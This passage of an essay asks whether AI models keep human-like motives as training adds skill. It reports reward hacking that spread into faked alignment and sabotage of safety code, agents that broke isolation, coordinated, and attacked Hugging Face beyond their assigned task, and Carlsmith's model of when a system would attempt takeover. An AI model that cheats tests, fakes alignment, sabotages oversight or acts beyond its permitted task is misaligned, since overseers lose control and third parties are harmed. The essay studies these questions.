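*Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring values. In its test, a language model reads about a baker who asks an expert for her opinion of their cake. The model is told the expert's private rating out of five stars, then chooses what she would say from eight phrases, such as "good", "terrible" and "not amazing". If she gives the cake one star, she has to weigh telling the truth against sparing the baker's feelings.

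The researchers used an existing mathematical model of polite speech to find the trade-off that best explained a series of such choices. One number in the model describes the balance a speaker wants to appear to strike, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. In an earlier experiment, this number was 0.49 for people trying to be informative, 0.37 for people trying to be kind and 0.36 for people trying to be both.

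Models that reason step by step scored about 0.2 higher than non-reasoning models from the same companies, a larger difference than the one between people trying to inform and people trying to be kind. Making the models reason for longer had no clear further effect.

This looks like a change in the strength of a familiar motive. Some people would rather be accurate than tactful, and the trained models seem to lean further that way. But we can't be sure that training for reasoning was responsible, because the study compared different products, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and ChatGPT-4o, which differ in many ways besides reasoning. The results also varied by company on a separate measure of how much a speaker cares about giving information. The reasoning versions of Claude and OpenAI's models scored higher, but Google's showed no significant change.

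Murthy and colleagues followed two smaller models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through training on ratings of their answers (a different method from outcome-based reinforcement learning). Most of the change in the models' trade-offs happened in the first quarter of training. Ratings that emphasised being helpful and harmless led to more weight on kindness than more general ratings did. But the starting model mattered more than the ratings or the training method. Qwen, which has a reputation for being better at mathematics, gave more weight to information than Llama did throughout training. This gives some support to the idea that what a model learns first has lasting effects.

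In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), models chose their own goals while learning, and they chose differently from people. Instructions to act like human participants didn't reduce the difference much, and it remained when the researchers replaced the meaningful words in the task with invented ones. Choosing goals resembles acting on a motive, such as curiosity or persistence, but the study compared post-trained models with people, so it doesn't show whether training for skill caused the difference.

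### Cheating that spreads

The most worrying evidence comes from models that learn to cheat. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, for example by making a test pass when the program doesn't work. Training on outcomes naturally leads to this, because a successful cheat earns as much reward as an honest solution.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then gave it reinforcement learning on some of the company's real programming tasks, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious people. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the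 time.

Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing values, because the model's behavior changed in situations that had little to do with programming tests. It is direct evidence against the strongest form of the claim that training for skill leaves motives in place. But the researchers deliberately taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

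The persona selection model explains the spread quite well, because a character who cheats on tests is probably also willing to lie and sabotage. Marks and colleagues describe a similar earlier result, in which a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user went on to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

Anthropic's researchers found three ways to reduce the spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour. The first was to prevent the model from cheating. The second was to make its safety training more varied, since training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats but not when it worked alone on longer tasks. The third was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

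Marks and colleagues compare this method, known as inoculation prompting, to casting a child as a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to be a bully. Similarly, training on the same insecure code examples no longer made the model broadly malicious when the user's message asked for insecure code.

So these models' values changed because training pushed them towards the character of someone who cheats, not because they learned to program. Whether a model keeps its human-like motives may therefore depend less on how much skill developers add than on how often the training tasks reward dishonesty.

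The formula from Oh and colleagues suggests that training encourages cheating most on tasks where honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose that 99% of a model's attempts are honest and 1% are cheats, that cheating always passes the test, and that k is 1,000. If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, training raises the share of cheats to only about 1.2%. If the task is impossible to do honestly, the share rises to about 91%. These numbers are made up, but the contrast is a good reason to keep broken and impossible tasks out of training.

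### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Impossible tasks also contributed to a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills by running tens of thousands of AI agents, which are language models that carry out long computer tasks on their own. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate.

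According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake.

The agents seem to have wanted a passing score. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

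The incident is roughly what someone worried about alien optimizers would predict. The agents pursued the kind of result that outcome-based training rewards, and they knew the limits on their task but did not keep to them. The incident is weaker evidence about what training did to them, because nobody ran the same test on the models before their reinforcement learning.

The agents' behaviour towards each other was much more familiar. One reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD!" and expressed delight at finding others. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She reports that agents often helped their peers when this did nothing for their own task. Some risked failing so that the group could learn something useful, and others pressured them to do it, "in a very human way".

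Helping at one's own expense is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. The agents may have been imitating the loyalty of human teams, which would fit the persona selection model. They may also have learned in training to help whoever asks, and applied the habit to each other. In either case, their concern for their peers didn't extend to Hugging Face. Similarly, students who would never betray a friend can help each other cheat in an exam.

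These conclusions about aims are tentative. METR studied about 1,300 long transcripts, all from agents that had used the message board, so they provide little evidence about the many agents that never found it. The investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems they describe as often unreliable. Most of the reasoning they quote is easy to follow, but they say they couldn't work out what some passages meant.

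At least one agent refused to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes this agent concluding that another agent was probably behind the attack and calling this malicious. OpenAI was testing several models, so the agent that refused may have been trained differently from those that joined in. If it was trained the same way, then the same training led one agent to refuse and hundreds of others to help.

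## If skill and values can come apart, is that reassuring?

The separation of skill and values is only mildly reassuring. A very capable AI system could have decent motives, but its abilities would not give it those motives. Even ordinary human motives might be unsafe in such a system, because people have always acted on them under limits that the system could escape.

### The orthogonality thesis

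The best-known version of the idea that skill and values can be separate is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve an aim, so an extremely intelligent system might want only to count grains of sand.

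The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a clever mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, while independence is about how much we can infer about values from skill in the minds we meet. The Argentine chess masters' patience about money is evidence against full independence, but not against the orthogonality thesis, since an impatient grandmaster is still possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who worry about AI often defend the claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one. To show that dangerous goals are likely, they need evidence about how developers build AI systems.

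Experts with ordinary motives fit the thesis. Najdorf is one point on the graph, and Bostrom would expect most other people to be close to him. Bostrom describes the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as near neighbours in the space of possible minds.

### Could a very intelligent mind discover morality?

The main philosophical objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* imagines a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. The essay argues that if some things really are worth pursuing, this mind would realise that pleasure is one of them and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly if it were fully rational. The author isn't entirely convinced, but gives the thesis only about a 50% chance of being true.

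Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that this objection assumes that objective moral truths exist (moral realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them moves the agent to act on them (moral internalism). Philosophers dispute all three assumptions.

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

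Dung argues that the objection fails even if all three assumptions are true. A strict internalist can't deny that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers about right and wrong without caring about either. The internalist says only that the professor isn't *sincerely* judging that cruelty is wrong, because a sincere judgement would come with some motivation. Similarly, internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligent system that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. It implies only that the system didn't mean what it said.

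Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a system would need general intelligence like ours to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrower ability, finding the means to a given goal. A person brought up to count sand grains could reflect on that goal and give it up, so a superhuman general intelligence should be able to do the same.

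Dung replies that being able to change a goal is different from wanting to. A system that cared only about paperclips would foresee that giving up this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it would have no reason to give it up.

His reply is most convincing for a mind with a single goal. People revise their goals partly because they have many that conflict, and a language model trained on human writing may do so for the same reason. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but doubts that a crude goal would survive open-ended reflection. Even if that is right, good values might not survive such reflection either. Someone who loses their religion may give up its prejudices but also lose their main reason for giving to charity.

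A newer paper, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), argues that separating skill from values is unrealistic. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so on this view evolved intelligence always has values built into it. This is plausible for animals, but it doesn't show that every learning system needs an animal's values. Dung notes that developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, even the score in a video game. Some of these systems learn to collect points forever by moving in circles. He leaves open whether such arbitrary rewards could teach a system the full range of real-world tasks.

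### Ordinary motives with extraordinary abilities

An AI system that became vastly more capable than people but kept human motives would be ambitious and loyal to its own group. It might also share our tendency to believe whatever suits us.

Other people limit the damage a skilled person can do. A politician who wants to rule forever needs soldiers and officials who will obey, and also has to sleep and will eventually die. A scientist who has fooled herself about a favourite theory has rivals who want to prove her wrong. But a language model can run as thousands of copies at once, and a sufficiently capable one might not need anyone's cooperation. It could also argue so well for a convenient belief that nobody else could find the mistake.

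Von Neumann is one example, though one life can't prove anything general. He helped found game theory, did important work on quantum mechanics and early computers, and contributed to the atomic bomb. Friends remembered his love of jokes and parties. Around 1950, he also favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. *Life* magazine's obituary quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

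John von Neumann wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union for familiar reasons. He had lived through a brief communist regime in Hungary as a teenager, hated communism, and feared for the country that had taken him in. Many less gifted people also wanted such a war, so we can't blame his intelligence for the idea, but it didn't keep him from supporting it either. Most importantly, he could only give advice, and American presidents rejected preventive war. An AI system with the same fears and loyalties, and the means to act alone, would not have needed their permission.

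### Does power corrupt?

Psychologists have tried to test whether power makes people behave worse. In 1972, David Kipnis asked students to manage the workers in a simulated business. Some could change the workers' pay or dismiss them, while others had to rely on persuasion. The workers were fictional, so any difference in how the students treated them came from the students. The students with more power tried harder to control the workers, thought less of their work and wanted less to do with them socially.

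Many later studies seemed to support this. *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* lists findings that powerful people are less compassionate, more cynical and worse at seeing another person's point of view. In a typical experiment, some participants recall a time when they had power over someone, and researchers then compare their behaviour with that of other participants.

This research has not replicated well. A researcher looked for a modern replication of Kipnis's study and found none. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a well-known experiment on power and perspective-taking, and the attempt failed.

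Another experiment found that feeling powerful made people much better at golf and darts, by about 0.7 standard deviations. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* combined the original results with new ones and found an effect of 0.19, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero. The result concerns motor skill rather than ethics, but it suggests that small studies of power can greatly exaggerate its effects.

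Some results are disputed. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated an experiment on how power affects stereotyping, with 295 participants instead of the original 113. In *Social and Personal Power*, the original researchers replied that the new data largely supported them. They acknowledged that the effect on stereotyping was weaker, but attributed this to an unreliable measure. *When those who know do share* describes five experiments, with 1,305 people in total, in which giving people power did not make them less willing to share information with their group.

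Some evidence of harm also comes from outside the laboratory. In one field experiment, employees reported treating co-workers more abusively on days when researchers had prompted them to feel powerful.

One explanation for this mixture is that power mostly strengthens the motives people already have. *Power as Active Self* proposes that it makes people act more consistently on the concerns active in their minds at the time. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes a German study in which 76 people imprisoned for high-level white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers who were not in prison. That fits the explanation, but the difference could also arise because narcissists take more risks or are easier to catch.

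The failed replications are only limited comfort about AI, because remembering a time when you were in charge is very different from being able to do whatever you like. No ethical experiment could give someone that kind of freedom. If power mainly magnifies existing priorities, small flaws in an AI system's motives could matter much more as it became more capable.

### How human do safe motives have to be?

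The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI system's motives can differ a good deal from ours and still be safe, as long as the system isn't trying as hard as it can to achieve long-term ends of its own. He made the argument in a November 2025 essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, shortly before he joined Anthropic.

Carlsmith agrees with the pessimists that if a system reshaped the entire future to suit its values, even slightly wrong values would probably produce a world that people considered almost worthless. He adds that the usual arguments for this also apply to slight differences between people's values. So a grandmaster's motives would not be good enough for such a system. Perfect values wouldn't stop it from seizing power either, because it could do more good once it was in charge.

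He would rather have systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Whether they do so depends mainly on how they judge their own actions. Someone with a firm rule against lying refuses to lie now even if that means telling five lies later, while someone who wants to minimise how many lies they tell would lie now to avoid those five.

Carlsmith thinks that rules forbidding certain actions can tolerate more error than goals a system tries to maximise. Image classifiers recognise cats quite reliably, despite some mistakes no human would make. Generating the most cat-like image possible is much harder, because the search exploits every flaw in the system's idea of a cat. Refusing to seize power is more like recognising cats, since the system only has to notice that an action is forbidden.

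He imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such a system could still be safe if the two concepts also matched in the dangerous situations it faced. Two honest people probably disagree about a few strange cases too, and we can still trust both.

His account of when a system would turn on its developers has four parts: how much it wants the power it could gain (G), how much it fears failing (F), how much it dislikes the methods it would have to use (D), and how satisfied it would be with the best permitted option (S). A rough way to combine them is to say that a system with a probability p of success will try if

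p × G − (1 − p) × F − D > S

Suppose that G and F are both 10, D is 4 and S is 1. If the system has a 50% chance of success, the left side is −4 and the system behaves. If it has a 90% chance, the left side is 4 and the system tries to take over. These numbers are made up, but a system's behaviour can change drastically in this way while its motives stay the same. Preservation would therefore not be enough to make a system safe, which is one reason Carlsmith also wants developers to restrict what a system can do.

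The hardest cases for Carlsmith's argument are systems that have to pursue long-term goals to be useful. If someone tells a system to make as much money as possible over ten years, a rule against lying may just lead it to a harmful method that involves no lies. If a rule has too little weight, the system will break it when the incentive is strong enough, but too much weight can make the system too cautious to do its job. Carlsmith acknowledges these problems and says relying on superhuman systems with alien motives would be extremely dangerous. He hopes researchers can use less capable systems to find a better method first.

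His argument also gives little support to the argument from human experts. By "human-like" motives he means motives based on human concepts, so he would include a system that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, as long as its concept of a paperclip matched ours. In his view, safety depends on a reliable refusal to seize power, which many people with ordinary motives might lack if they were sure of success.

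### Can a persona guide a superhuman system?

Bostrom suggested in 2012 that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit the person's motives and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent. He warned that copying or enhancing the mind could easily corrupt those motives. A language model's persona is a much looser copy of a person, since the model learns it from what people wrote.

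Some sceptics think a persona gives no guidance beyond human ability, because it has no examples to follow there. They also suggest that training could weaken the persona. Suppose a model already reasons about as well as the cleverest people do in writing, and reinforcement learning then rewards its best attempts, which go beyond anything a person has written. The parts of the model that learned to predict people would contribute less to those attempts, so they would lose influence to newer parts. The model may also face choices involving ideas no human has had, and its persona would have no settled opinion about them.

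One reply is that fiction is full of superhuman characters, some of them kind, such as the artificial Minds in Iain Banks's Culture novels. But a human novelist wrote everything those characters say, so a model can learn from them how a person imagines a superhuman mind, and not how one would really think. (The stories could still influence what such a system tried to be.)

Another reply is that developers can keep correcting the persona, by alternating training on difficult problems with training on character, or by rewarding reasoning that shows concern for people. This should help as long as people can tell good behaviour from a convincing imitation, which gets harder as the system's work becomes more difficult to understand.

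The most practical reply is that developers may not need superhuman personas. Human writing has many examples of careful, honest researchers, so a model could simulate researchers of roughly human ability to work on making more capable systems safe. Carlsmith hopes for something similar. Companies would still have to wait for the results, and someone would have to check them.

Ordinary moral concepts can probably still give some guidance to a system with superhuman skill. A system that finds a proof no human could have found can still report honestly whether it has checked every step, and the ordinary concept of honesty covers that case well. The sceptics have a better argument about decisions unlike anything in human experience.

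A superhuman system could also be dangerous because it follows its persona closely. Human writing includes many stories about servants who obey until they are strong enough to rebel. A model with a persona like that might behave well throughout training and turn on people once it believed they couldn't stop it, and its motives would be recognizably human.

### Beyond the best human

In chess, machines have already gone far beyond the human range. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, has a rating of about 2,840, while lists of computer ratings put the strongest engine, Stockfish, at roughly 3,650. The gap of about 800 points is more than twice the gap between Carlsen and a grandmaster rated 2,500. (The comparison is approximate, because the engines earn their ratings mostly by playing each other.) In the standard rating formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is

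1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

For a gap of 800 points, this is 1/101, so Carlsen could expect about one point from a hundred games.

The evidence about people's motives comes entirely from below that gap. Intelligence is almost unrelated to agreeableness within the human range, but we can infer little from that about what happens beyond it. Similarly, someone who had studied water only between 20°C and 80°C might conclude that heat has no effect on whether it is liquid, and wrongly expect it to still be liquid at 120°C.

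The same could be true of motives. Imagine that concern for others changes with ability by

−(x ÷ 10)⁴

where both the change and x, a mind's distance above average ability, are in human standard deviations. For the top one person in 10,000, x is about 3.7 and the loss is less than 0.02 standard deviations, which no existing study could detect. At x = 20, the loss is 16 standard deviations. There is no reason to believe this particular formula, and with a plus sign instead of the minus, it would predict superhuman kindness. The human data can't tell the two apart.

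Carlsmith's threshold is a more concrete reason to expect a sudden change. Hardly anyone has ever had a 90% chance of taking over the world, so we have almost no evidence about how ordinary people would behave with that chance.

Comparisons between people also hold constant many things that differ between people and language models. A grandmaster and a beginner, for example, both have human brains and human childhoods.

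Developers could avoid some of this extrapolation. Carlsmith suggests making a system more capable only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then testing it thoroughly at its new level before trusting it with anything important. Developers would then always have evidence about a system as capable as the one they planned to use. But the tests would be misleading if the system behaved well only because it predicted that misbehaving wouldn't yet succeed.
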